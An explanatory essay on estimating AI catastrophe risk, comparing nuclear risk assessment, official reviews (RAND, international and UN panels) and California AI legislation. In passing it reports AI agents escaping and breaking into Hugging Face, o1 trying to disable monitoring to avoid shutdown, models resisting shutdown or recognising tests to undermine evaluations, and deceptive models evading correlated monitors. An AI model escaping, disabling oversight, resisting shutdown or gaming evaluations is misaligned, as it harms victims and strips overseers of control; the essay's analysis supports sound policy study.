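In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full probabilistic risk assessment of commercial reactors. American power reactors had not yet had a major accident, so Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his team used event trees, fault trees and the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves to estimate the chance of a core melting. Their estimate was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

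After much criticism of the study, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The group reported in 1978 that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. But its members could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and they thought the error ranges were "greatly understated". The data on failures were thin, and it had been hard to allow for human error and for causes that disable several safeguards at once. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, for example, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle had recently set fire to some insulation, and the flames had damaged cables that served several safety systems.

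In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, so the study's central estimate implied only about a 2.5% chance of a core melt. If the true rate had been ten times higher, the chance would have been about 22%. One accident is not enough to determine which rate was right, but it made the Lewis group's doubts look reasonable.

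The study was more useful for identifying the main sources of risk. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, routine equipment problems and human error contributed more to the risk. The Three Mile Island accident began with a routine equipment problem, after which a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. In 1988 the NRC asked the operators of every American nuclear plant to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most used probabilistic risk assessment.

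In the water example, the ranking of weaknesses can be right even if the estimate of total risk is wrong. If new sensors missed the change 10% of the time instead of 20%, the chance that staff fail to notice would drop from about 5% to 3%, and the total risk would fall by 40%. Guaranteeing a prompt response would reduce the total risk by 19%. The sensors would still be the better choice if the estimated chance of someone getting into the office network were wrong by a factor of 100, because that error would change the risk by the same factor under either option.

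An error inside the fault tree is more serious. If the response fails 10% of the time instead of the estimated 1%, guaranteeing the response would cut the risk by 71%, while the new sensors would cut it by only 13%. Reactor engineers can check such failure rates against records of thousands of pumps and valves, but analysts of AI misuse have fewer records.

### Numbers for AI-assisted cyberattacks

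The nonprofit SaferAI has tried the method on AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, each divided into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. A Monte Carlo simulation combines estimates of how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. The result is an estimate of the uplift that AI gives attackers at a given level of benchmark performance.

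In its simplest form, such a calculation is

expected harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

If expected harm is the product of four inputs and AI raises each by 50%, expected harm becomes about five times as large (1.5^4), even though no single increase looks alarming. A percentage error in any input changes the total by the same percentage, so the least certain input can cause the largest error in the total.

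The most uncertain input in a risk model may well be the number of attackers, which laboratory tests cannot measure. Suppose estimates of that number span a factor of 30, while tests have narrowed estimates of the chance of success to a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, the combined risk estimate spans a factor of about 32. Perfect knowledge of the chance of success would reduce that only to 30. A government in this position would learn more from better police and intelligence records than from another round of tests.

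Analysts can update estimates linked to benchmarks whenever a company releases a new model. But someone still has to judge what a given score implies for a real attack, and a benchmark stops being useful for updates once models reach the top of its scale, as GPT-6 Astra has on ExploitBench.

The case for publishing numbers despite these problems is that people can correct them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* argues that explicit estimates let experts refine them together, which qualitative judgements alone do not allow. For example, a critic who thinks AI has doubled the number of attackers, when the analyst assumed a rise of 10%, can change that one input and see how the risk estimate changes.

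### Pathways without numbers

Some analysts describe how a catastrophe could happen without quantifying the risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps how six risks could develop, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. Each pathway runs from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For a biological weapon, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of the agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

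A map like this helps a government find where a safeguard could interrupt the pathway. But without probabilities, it can't show whether money is better spent on screening DNA orders or on restricting the model.

Chin also distinguishes risks that follow a sequence of steps from risks that arise when many parts of a system interact. An attack with a biological weapon mostly follows a sequence, so an event tree suits it. A small disruption in a tightly run supply chain may spread through feedback until the system collapses, even though each part works as intended. For such cases, Chin recommends methods like Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers look for ways that control over a whole system could fail. These methods can uncover dangers that an event tree would miss, but they do not normally produce a probability.

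### What is missing for loss of control

Loss of control means AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way for people to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls assessing loss of control "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

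Researchers can test some of the abilities involved in a loss of control, such as whether an AI system can copy itself to another computer or resist being shut down. Casper and Mindermann treat the results as early evidence about separate abilities, and they judged in July 2026 that AI could not yet cause a full loss of control. The same month, OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. The company stopped them, so the incident is consistent with that judgement, but it shows that some of the steps now also happen outside laboratories.

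An event tree would also need the probability that a system uses such abilities when it has the opportunity. Casper and Mindermann say the science of measuring this is immature, and that models that recognise tests have already undermined some evaluations. They want tests that are harder to recognise or game. They also note that AI companies make little use of the structured methods common in nuclear safety and aviation, and that few audits cover how a company would respond to a warning.

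Some routes to loss of control have no clear starting event for an event tree. People might deliberately release a highly autonomous system, or hand over economic and political decisions so gradually that no single step looks like an accident. An analyst could describe these routes in a scenario, but would struggle to decide what counts as an attempt or a failure.

Shared causes of failure are a particular problem. Suppose a company relies on tests before release, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and staff who review its work, and each would miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 1 time in 1,000. But a model that is good at deception may get past all three for the same reason, and then the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and Casper and Mindermann warn that people may struggle to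 verify the result. A monitor that is a copy of the model it watches probably has the same faults.

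## How official reviews combine the evidence

The main official reviews that combine many kinds of evidence agree that AI could contribute to a catastrophe, but their summaries give no probability of their own. Official thresholds for catastrophe also differ widely. California's law starts at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, while the lowest category of deaths in the American national review is "millions or fewer".

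### Six hazards side by side

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. The act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* (2022) title, defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm human civilisation or set it back worldwide. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to send Congress expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years. The Secretary must also estimate the risk from particular threats "where reasonably feasible and credible". The act refers to "emerging technologies" but does not name AI.

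The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to a research centre that RAND runs for it. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed unclassified research on AI and five other hazards. (This is Anu Narayanan, not the Arvind Narayanan who wrote with Kapoor.) The table gives the likelihoods they reported and the chance each implies over the act's 30-year period if the yearly chance is constant.

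| Hazard | Reported likelihood | Implied chance in 30 years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | Once in 10 million years | 3 in a million | Geological record and astronomy |
| Supervolcano | Once in 15,000 years | 0.2% | Clear that eruptions happen, less clear when or with what global effects |
| Nuclear war | Negligible to over 80% this century | Almost 0 to over 38% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
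| Warming of more than 4°C | Under 1% | Not given | Good near-term forecasts, weaker for later decades |
| Severe pandemic | No figure | None | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | None | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The hazards with the most reliable estimates add very little to the total that Congress asked for. The combined risk from supervolcanoes and large asteroids is about 0.2% over 30 years. If the true risk from AI were 5%, it would be 25 times as large, and an error of one percentage point in estimating it would change the total by more than the entire risk from those two hazards.

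Willis and colleagues' summary does not give the total the act requires. They explain that evidence is sparse for many of the hazards, and that ranking such different processes by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". According to the publisher's description, RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* gives likelihoods only "where feasible". Giving them only where feasible is a defensible reading of the act's wording on individual threats, but the act requires a total without that exception.

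AI was harder to assess than the other hazards because it has caused no past catastrophes to count, its danger depends on what people decide about safety and use, and it could do much of its harm by making other hazards worse. For example, Willis and colleagues describe how a faulty AI system might give a leader a false warning of incoming enemy missiles. To estimate that risk, an analyst needs the chance of nuclear war without AI, and they say no credible estimate of it exists.

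This overlap also makes it easy to count the same risk twice. Suppose the chance of nuclear war over 30 years is 10% without AI and 12% with it. A table listing 12% for nuclear war and 2% for AI would seem to total 14%, although the actual risk is 12%.

### What RAND concluded about AI

Willis and colleagues quote surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a 2% or 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but they treat these figures as a guide to opinion in the field. They themselves judge that there is "inadequate evidence" that AI's effects on other hazards would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years, and they found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take power from humanity in that time.

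A lack of evidence, like a model's failure on a test, is reassuring only if researchers would probably have found a real danger. For climate change, Willis and colleagues could search a huge literature and report that no published study suggested a single event killing a quarter of the population. The literature on AI takeover was small, and nobody in 2024 could test the AI systems that will exist in 2054. The two works they cite for their conclusion about takeover concern AI consciousness and whether models' sudden new abilities are a mirage, and neither subject settles what AI will be able to do in 30 years.

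They seem to recognise the problem, because they warn in a footnote that low confidence does not mean low probability. By the same reasoning, "no compelling evidence" does not mean "unlikely".

Their advice on emergency response is weaker. For every other hazard, they list ways to respond and recover, such as stockpiling food or evacuating people. For AI, they write that this is "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. Yet their chapter on AI describes attacks on power grids that could cut electricity to hospitals, and an emergency agency can supply generators without knowing whether an AI system caused the blackout.

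Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, called the assessment well done and "an excellent starting point". He writes mainly about climate change and stresses that the assessment did not find climate change to be an existential risk. He also argues that experts give too much attention to familiar hazards and too little to those for which society is wholly unprepared. If he is right, a government should not set its priorities by the quality of the evidence, since the hazards with the best evidence are usually the ones studied longest.

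The first assessment was due by 23 December 2023 and came out about ten months late. No update appears to have followed, and the act doesn't require another until December 2033. A ten-year interval is reasonable for volcanoes, but AI changes faster, and the official American comparison of global hazards already predates the first models that could do a day's work.

### Two international panels

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and AISI provides its secretariat, according to the office of the report's chair. A team of more than 30 people, led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. Government nominees, senior scientists, companies and civil society groups then commented on a combined draft, but the writers decided the final text.

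Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025 and covered only "emerging risks", meaning risks from the most capable general-purpose systems. They concluded that existing systems could not cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also reported that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. They found it hard to judge how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and equipment still holds novices back.

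The second panel belongs to the United Nations, whose General Assembly created it in 2025 and appointed 40 scientists and other experts to it the following February. They first met in March and published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel covers a much wider range of subjects than Bengio and colleagues do, including farming, schools, jobs and human rights. Its first full report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release.

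The panel's main statement on catastrophe is that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective ways of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It adds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It attaches no probability to any of this. The panel describes the report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect every member to endorse every point.

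Three months is very little time to review such a large field. The United Nations panel describes a 1,000% surge in the rate at which Mozilla found flaws in its Firefox browser with the help of AI. The figures it gives, a rise from 20 or 30 security fixes a month to 423, amount to an increase of at least 1,300%. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, but it is a reason to check the report's other numbers before relying on them.

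The panel also had to leave out military uses of AI, because the General Assembly limited it to civilian matters. That rules out false warnings of a nuclear attack, one of the main routes to catastrophe in the RAND assessment, and chemical and biological weapons where they concern the military. A government that relied only on the UN panel could therefore miss some of the worst things AI might contribute to, however good the panel's science was.

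### Intelligence and interviews

The American intelligence agencies publish a threat assessment every year. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, presented the latest to the Senate on 18 March 2026. In an opening statement, Gabbard (2026) said it met a legal duty and represented the agencies' joint view of threats to Americans. The introduction to ODNI's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) likewise says it reflects the insights of all the agencies. (ODNI is Gabbard's office.)

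Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a major theme of the assessment, which covers AI's use in combat and its importance for economic competition. *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes a similar emphasis on rivalry between countries, with China as the main competitor. Whether AI could cause a disaster that nobody intended is a separate question. An agency could be right that a rival's progress threatens the United States and still have no view on whether either country can control the AI it builds.

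Intelligence agencies intercept messages and recruit informants, so they may be able to help estimate the number of would-be attackers, which laboratory tests cannot measure. But the public cannot see these sources and so cannot judge how strong they are.

A 2024 report by the company Gladstone AI, commissioned by the State Department, relied on private interviews with more than 200 people, including government officials and staff at leading AI companies. It warned that advanced AI could in the worst case threaten human extinction, and it recommended legal limits on the computing power used to train models.

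RAND and Gladstone both worked for the American government and published in the same year, but they relied on different evidence. Willis and colleagues at RAND read published research, which takes time to appear and leaves out much of what companies know. Gladstone's interviewees could describe what they had seen at work that month. However, worried people may be more willing to talk, and readers cannot check what someone said in private. Two hundred interviews are good evidence that informed people were alarmed, but much weaker evidence that the danger was as large as those people thought.

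The Gladstone report is now mainly of historical interest, because researchers have since tested or observed some of what its interviewees could only describe. For example, outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Reviewers can now cite such an incident instead of an insider's fear of one, although the break-in did far less harm than the interviewees feared.

### Where the reviews agree and differ

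| Review | Main evidence | Conclusion about AI and catastrophe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | Published research up to 2024 | AI could worsen other hazards, but evidence of a global catastrophe within 30 years is inadequate | Likelihood "deeply uncertain" |
| Bengio and colleagues | Research published before December 2025 | Existing systems cannot cause a loss of control but are gaining relevant abilities | No probability in the summary |
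| United Nations | Research and discussion up to mid-2026 | Weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | "Broad consensus", no probability |
| Gladstone AI | More than 200 interviews up to 2024 | The worst case is human extinction | Depends on private testimony |

Despite their differences in tone, the RAND team and both international panels agree that AI can help people who want to cause harm, that the size of the effect is uncertain, and that better measurement is needed. Willis and colleagues pointed out that an attacker needs physical tools as well as knowledge to make a biological weapon. The United Nations panel reported that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed, but said that scientists do not yet understand the actual extent of the risk. The panel's claim about expertise goes further than the results of the Massachusetts trial of novices, which found no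 clear benefit from AI.

The reviews appear to disagree most sharply about loss of control, but much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions, and their answers do not contradict each other. Willis and colleagues found no compelling evidence that AI could take over within 30 years. Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing systems could not yet escape control for good. The UN panel found that no one had a reliable way to prevent loss of control.

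Who bears the burden of proof matters even more. Willis and colleagues in effect put it on people who think there is a danger, and found that they had not met it. The UN panel put it on people who think AI agents are safe by pointing out that no scientific guarantee exists. Two teams with the same evidence could reach these different conclusions. The law already uses both approaches. A drug company must show that its product is safe before selling it, while a prosecutor must prove that a crime was committed. Which approach should apply to AI is a decision for politicians that further testing cannot settle.

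Some of the difference comes from newer evidence. Between the RAND assessment and the UN panel's report, the tasks models could complete grew from minutes to many hours long, and researchers showed in laboratories that some models would break safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Willis and colleagues described fears of AI takeover as "thought exercises", which was fair for most of the evidence in 2024 but is out of date now that experimenters can test some of the behaviour involved.

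The remaining difference is one of scale. A blackout that killed 1,000 people could count as a catastrophe under California's law if it met the law's other conditions, but it would not set back human civilisation. RAND's finding of inadequate evidence for a global catastrophe should therefore give a Californian official little reassurance.

### Whether the agreement is independent

Reviews that agree strengthen the evidence only if they could have been wrong for different reasons. Suppose a competent review warns of a danger 80% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it is not. If the odds start out even, one warning raises the probability that the danger is real to 80%. A second, independent warning raises it to 94% (odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1).

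If the second team simply repeats the first, its warning adds nothing and the chance stays at 80%. If it repeats the first team half the time and works independently the other half, its warning multiplies the odds by

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

The combined odds are then 6 to 1, or 86%, which is closer to the value of one review than of two.

The two international reviews are far from independent of each other. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Two more members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers on the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel cites that report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma, which it describes in almost the same terms. Both reviews also cite METR's time horizons, and both rely on AI companies for much of their information about cyberattacks.

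The overlap extends to other work on the subject. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann led the Singapore Consensus. Casper was also one of the writers of Bengio's report, and Mindermann was Bengio's scientific adviser. When they judged in July 2026 that AI could not yet cause a full loss of control, they were largely repeating a judgement they had helped prepare five months earlier. A staff member of SaferAI, which models cyber risk, led one of the chapters in Bengio's report, and the OECD developed the scenarios the report used.

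It is reasonable for reviews to share members, because the field is small and a panel that excluded everyone who had worked on another review would lose many of the best-qualified people. But the number of reports that agree matters less than the number of separate observations behind them. Mozilla's count of repaired flaws is useful because Mozilla's own engineers had to repair them, which makes the count partly independent of Anthropic's account of how well its model found them. A government that wanted an independent second opinion could ask a separate team to assess the original data before reading the first review.

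### What consensus drafting gains and hides

A text that many experts have checked is less likely to contain a serious error or one author's pet theory. It is also harder for a government to dismiss, especially if its own nominee commented on the draft. Bengio and colleagues' advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned publicly that AI could take over, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that probabilities of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. Points that remain after people who disagree this much have commented deserve some trust.

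However, the approval is weaker than it looks. The International AI Safety Report carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, its contributors or the governments that supported it. The countries it lists as nominating advisers include China but not the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did review the draft. They could correct mistakes that outsiders would miss, but they also had an interest in softer wording. Publishing reviewers' comments with the writers' replies, as the UN's climate panel does, lets readers see whether reviewers corrected mistakes or softened the wording.

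Consensus drafting can also hide how much the experts disagree. An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and one who puts it at 50% can both sign a statement that AI "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A government reading that statement cannot tell which view is more likely to be right or how many of the experts hold each.

A panel can report disagreement in numbers. On economic growth, the United Nations panel gives forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% in ten years to a roughly tenfold rise in output under full automation, along with the median of a large survey of experts. The evidence for some of those forecasts is hardly better than the evidence about catastrophe, but readers can see the whole range and ask what assumptions produce it.

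The 40 members could do the same for catastrophe by each writing down a probability for a precisely defined event, with reasons, before discussing it. The panel could then publish all the answers anonymously, without endorsing any of them. The figures would still be opinions, with all the weaknesses of expert forecasts. But a government considering a measure that is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above 2% would know how many of the 40 members thought the risk was above that level.

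## Whether a review can take the place of a rule

In 2024 Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill and commissioned a review of frontier AI instead. In November 2026 his administration proposed much of what he had vetoed and some stronger measures, although neither the review nor anything else had settled how likely a catastrophe was. The events between those decisions show how a review can help a government decide whether to regulate, and which questions it leaves open.

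### What the California Report delivered

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, presented eight principles without arguing for or against any particular law. They wanted companies to disclose more about safety, outsiders to test models, and the state to protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harm. They also advised legislators to make any threshold in a law easy to revise.

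Bommasani and colleagues describe what models could do in early 2025 and note that the computing used in training was growing about fourfold a year. They repeat the first International AI Safety Report's finding that experts disagreed about the pace of future progress. Their account of capabilities and risks contains no forecast or probability of its own, so most people wouldn't call it a trajectory analysis. It also isn't an independent second opinion, because it builds directly on the international report.

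In the preamble to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom described the experts' work as based on "empirical, science-based analysis" of capabilities and risks, and no longer mentioned a trajectory.

The experts had a reasonable defence, since Newsom had also asked them for help with guardrails and a forecast from June 2025 would not have held up well. But a legislature cannot work out from principles how soon to act, and a legislator who wanted to know whether SB 1047 had been premature would not have found the answer in the report.

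Bommasani and colleagues are more useful on what should count as evidence. Medicine can often rely on randomised trials, but the science of testing AI is immature, so they also accept historical comparison, modelling and simulation. They point out that we can predict the enormous harm a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. Physicists, however, could base that prediction on a tested theory of nuclear reactions.

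They also found that evidence of weapons and loss-of-control risks had grown in the three months since their draft. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In laboratory tests, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable a monitoring mechanism 5% of the time when it was led to believe it would be shut down.

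Most of the evidence about weapons came from the companies' own documents and concerned models' knowledge. The Massachusetts trial of novices, which began the same month the California Report came out, found no clear benefit from AI in the laboratory. The California Report was right that the evidence had grown, but much more of the new evidence was about models' capabilities than about the other steps in making a weapon.

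### Lessons from tobacco, oil and the internet

The report's historical cases mostly concern warnings that governments or companies ignored. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, but the first American rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet. Oil companies modelled global warming fairly accurately while telling the public the science was uncertain. Computer scientists described the internet's security problems years before 1988, when a student's runaway program infected 5 to 10% of connected machines within a day.

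These cases are a biased sample because the dangers were all real. A fairer sample would include warnings that turned out to be exaggerated. In the 1970s, for example, biologists feared that combining DNA from different species might create dangerous organisms. The US government imposed strict laboratory rules, then relaxed them within a few years when the work proved safer than expected.

The tobacco and oil cases are still a strong argument for compulsory disclosure. In both, companies held evidence that the public needed, and nobody could make them share it in time. The argument is strong because disclosure is useful whether the hidden evidence is alarming or reassuring. The cases are a much weaker argument for restricting what a company may build.

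Bommasani and colleagues also cite the Stern Review, a British government study of climate change. It estimated the cost of cutting emissions at about 1% of the world's annual output, and the cost of doing nothing at between 5% and 20%. Even the lowest estimate of the damage justifies acting. The Stern Review could produce these figures because scientists knew roughly how emissions affect temperature. A review of AI catastrophe has no such relationship to work from, and its range is likely to include some estimates that justify acting and some that do not.

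### The infrastructure analyses

The other half of Newsom's response to SB 1047 was to assign infrastructure work to Cal OES. The energy analysis began with his 2023 executive order (California Government Operations Agency, 2023), and SB 896 made such work a continuing duty. Under the law, the governor receives the full analyses, while legislators receive only the yearly summary (Public.Law, *Government Code section 11549.65*).

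No analysis of energy, water or communications under SB 896 appears to be public, and none of the summaries do either. In August 2026, Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* listed none of these documents for 2025 and no reports of any kind for 2026. The State of California's *Reports* page, which lists studies on generative AI, had five entries in July 2026, and none of their titles mentioned infrastructure.

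Cal OES may have completed the analyses and sent legislators a summary without posting it. It also has a good reason to keep the full analyses secret, because they could show attackers where to strike. But it could publish safer facts, such as how many water utilities it assessed and how many keep their control systems separate from their office networks. Without such information, outsiders can't tell whether the analyses were thorough or changed anything.

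Legislators have reason to ask how the state conducts such reviews. In a separate survey, the Department of Technology asked 204 state bodies whether they used high-risk automated decision systems, and all 198 that replied said no. *SB 833* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) calls this hard to reconcile with the wide and growing use of AI in state agencies.

When Newsom announced new protection for infrastructure on 10 August 2026, he gave other reasons. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026) cites AI developers' recent disclosures, a suspected Iran-linked operation against more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota, and proposed federal cuts to cybersecurity. It lists many earlier steps by the state but not the SB 896 analyses. The programme uses AI to find and repair weaknesses in state systems. It is easy to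 justify without knowing the chance of a catastrophe, because it also protects against ordinary criminals.

### From SB 53 to the proposals of November 2026

SB 53 follows the California Report fairly closely. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It also protects whistleblowers and sets up incident reporting, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that break it. But it doesn't require outside evaluation, which Bommasani and colleagues considered a key way to check companies' claims.

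Politics also shaped SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded changes to the bill meant to address opponents' concerns. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a CalMatters story, describes the law as a compromise that required transparency instead of giving the state control.

On 18 September 2026, after the break-ins by AI agents that summer, Newsom gave officials 59 days to assess four possible changes: placing independent inspectors inside the largest AI companies, having them verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments, giving frontier models a "kill switch", and including a range of losses of control in the definition of a critical safety incident. He asked whether such changes were feasible and likely to work, but not how likely a catastrophe was.

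*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) sets out the resulting proposals. They include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) | Proposals of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Developers take "reasonable care" | Developers write and follow their own frameworks | The state sets minimum standards |
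| Outside testing | Required | Not required | Required during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | Not required | Developers need a verified method, and the state can order its use in an emergency |
| Self-improvement | No cap | No cap | The state can impose a cap |

The minimum standards would apply to all AI companies, which addresses Newsom's 2024 complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller models. They would also apply to many firms that pose no serious danger, so the burden depends heavily on how much the standards require of those firms.

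Newsom's AI safety proposals are still recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### What changed the state's position

New evidence best explains the proposal to expand incident reporting. The Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, so officials could see a specific failure in the law and correct it. The case for outside checks also became stronger. In 2024 it rested largely on general distrust of companies assessing themselves, but by autumn 2026 Anthropic had missed an incident for months and withdrawn part of its first account of other incidents.

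The evidence for a state shutdown power is weaker. OpenAI stopped its own agents once it understood what they were doing. Noticing the problem was harder than stopping it, and a state official would usually notice later than the company. Shutdown authority would help most if a company knew about a danger and refused to act, which is a real possibility but not what happened at Hugging Face.

The politics changed at least as much as the evidence did. Lost Coast Outpost reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic caused alarm by warning that AI could "kill all humans". It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown, which several other industry leaders endorsed. Several of the largest developers had fought SB 1047, but by September OpenAI and Anthropic said they would commit to outside monitoring. President Trump dismissed the calls for a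 slowdown as a "conspiracy", which gave Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, an opponent on the issue.

The timing also suggests that incidents moved the state more than measurements did. In April 2026 AISI reported that a model had taken over a simulated company network for the first time. Newsom's September order reviews his earlier actions on AI and mentions none in response to that result. The new infrastructure programme and the order came within about two months of OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures in July. This is only one case, and the incidents were better evidence than the test in one respect, since they had real victims. But a government that reacts mainly to incidents will be slow to act on dangers that aren't preceded by smaller incidents.

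### How much evidence a rule needs

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, and Newsom disagreed in 2024 about whether SB 1047 had enough evidence behind it. The bill's duty to take reasonable care needed little more than evidence that models were gaining relevant abilities, because courts already expect people to take reasonable care over dangers that nobody has quantified. Applying the duty only to models that cost $100 million or more to train needed evidence that danger starts at about that size, and Newsom was right to question that threshold. But he never said what result from a trajectory analysis would have persuaded him to sign, so no review could clearly meet his own standard.

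Critics of SB 1047 also argued more broadly against regulating speculative harms. They said that people can imagine any number of disasters, but the costs of a rule are certain and are harder for start-ups and universities to bear than for large companies. Fei-Fei Li, whom Newsom later asked to help lead the review, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that the bill would hold back open-source and academic work without solving the problems it was meant to address. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection to basing policy on probabilities of extinction.

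However, "speculative" can describe either harms with no evidence behind them or harms that have not happened yet but follow from things people have measured. In 2024, an AI agent escaping a test and attacking a real company was a harm of the second kind, and two years later it had happened. The fact that nobody has seen a harm happen is therefore a poor reason by itself to reject a rule. This example does not prove the other warnings right, since an agent that can break into a server may be no help in making a biological virus, and a rule would still have costs.

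In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding strong evidence before acting can distort policy. Some risks are much easier to study than others, and companies control much of the information. A government that waits for proof will therefore neglect risks that are hard to study, even severe ones. The tobacco industry, where one executive wrote that "doubt is our product", showed that companies can use such a demand to delay regulation.

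Their argument explains why missing evidence is not reassuring, but it can't show which of the poorly studied risks are real. Taken alone, it would support a rule against almost anything. It can also make honest doubt look like a delaying tactic. In 2024, people with no financial stake doubted that chatbots helped novices make weapons, and the trial in Massachusetts gave them some support. Casper and colleagues largely avoid these problems by recommending that governments start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements for independent risk assessments and incident reports. Such rules are worth having even if the danger turns out to be small.

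Bommasani and colleagues reach much the same position, starting from support for evidence-based policy. They found that evidence was missing partly because nobody had to produce it. In a 2024 index of openness, major developers scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects on society. Rules that require disclosure would improve later decisions and be far less burdensome than rules that restrict models.

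SB 53 put that idea into practice, with mixed results. A rule can only generate evidence about what its definitions cover, and SB 53's definition of an incident did not cover the break-in, the most important incident of the law's first year. The public learned about it anyway, but not through the law's reporting rule. Information also helps prevent harm only if somebody acts on it. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss tobacco, calling transparency necessary but insufficient. Evidence-generating rules are a good first step when the danger is uncertain and there is time to learn, but they are a poor substitute for protection if the danger is already serious.

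### A rule that breaks even at 1%

Suppose a rule would cost $5 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. It is worth its cost if the chance without the rule is above

break-even probability = $5 billion / (0.5 × $1 trillion) = 1% a year

A careful review might conclude only that the chance is somewhere between 0.1% and 10% a year.

| Yearly chance without the rule | Expected damage prevented | Net benefit per year |
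|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5 billion | −$4.5 billion |
| 1% | $5 billion | $0 |
| 10% | $50 billion | $45 billion |

The review does not settle whether to adopt the rule, because the rule is bad at the bottom of the range and excellent at the top. Adopting it wastes $4.5 billion a year if the chance is really 0.1%, but rejecting it loses ten times as much if the chance is 10%.

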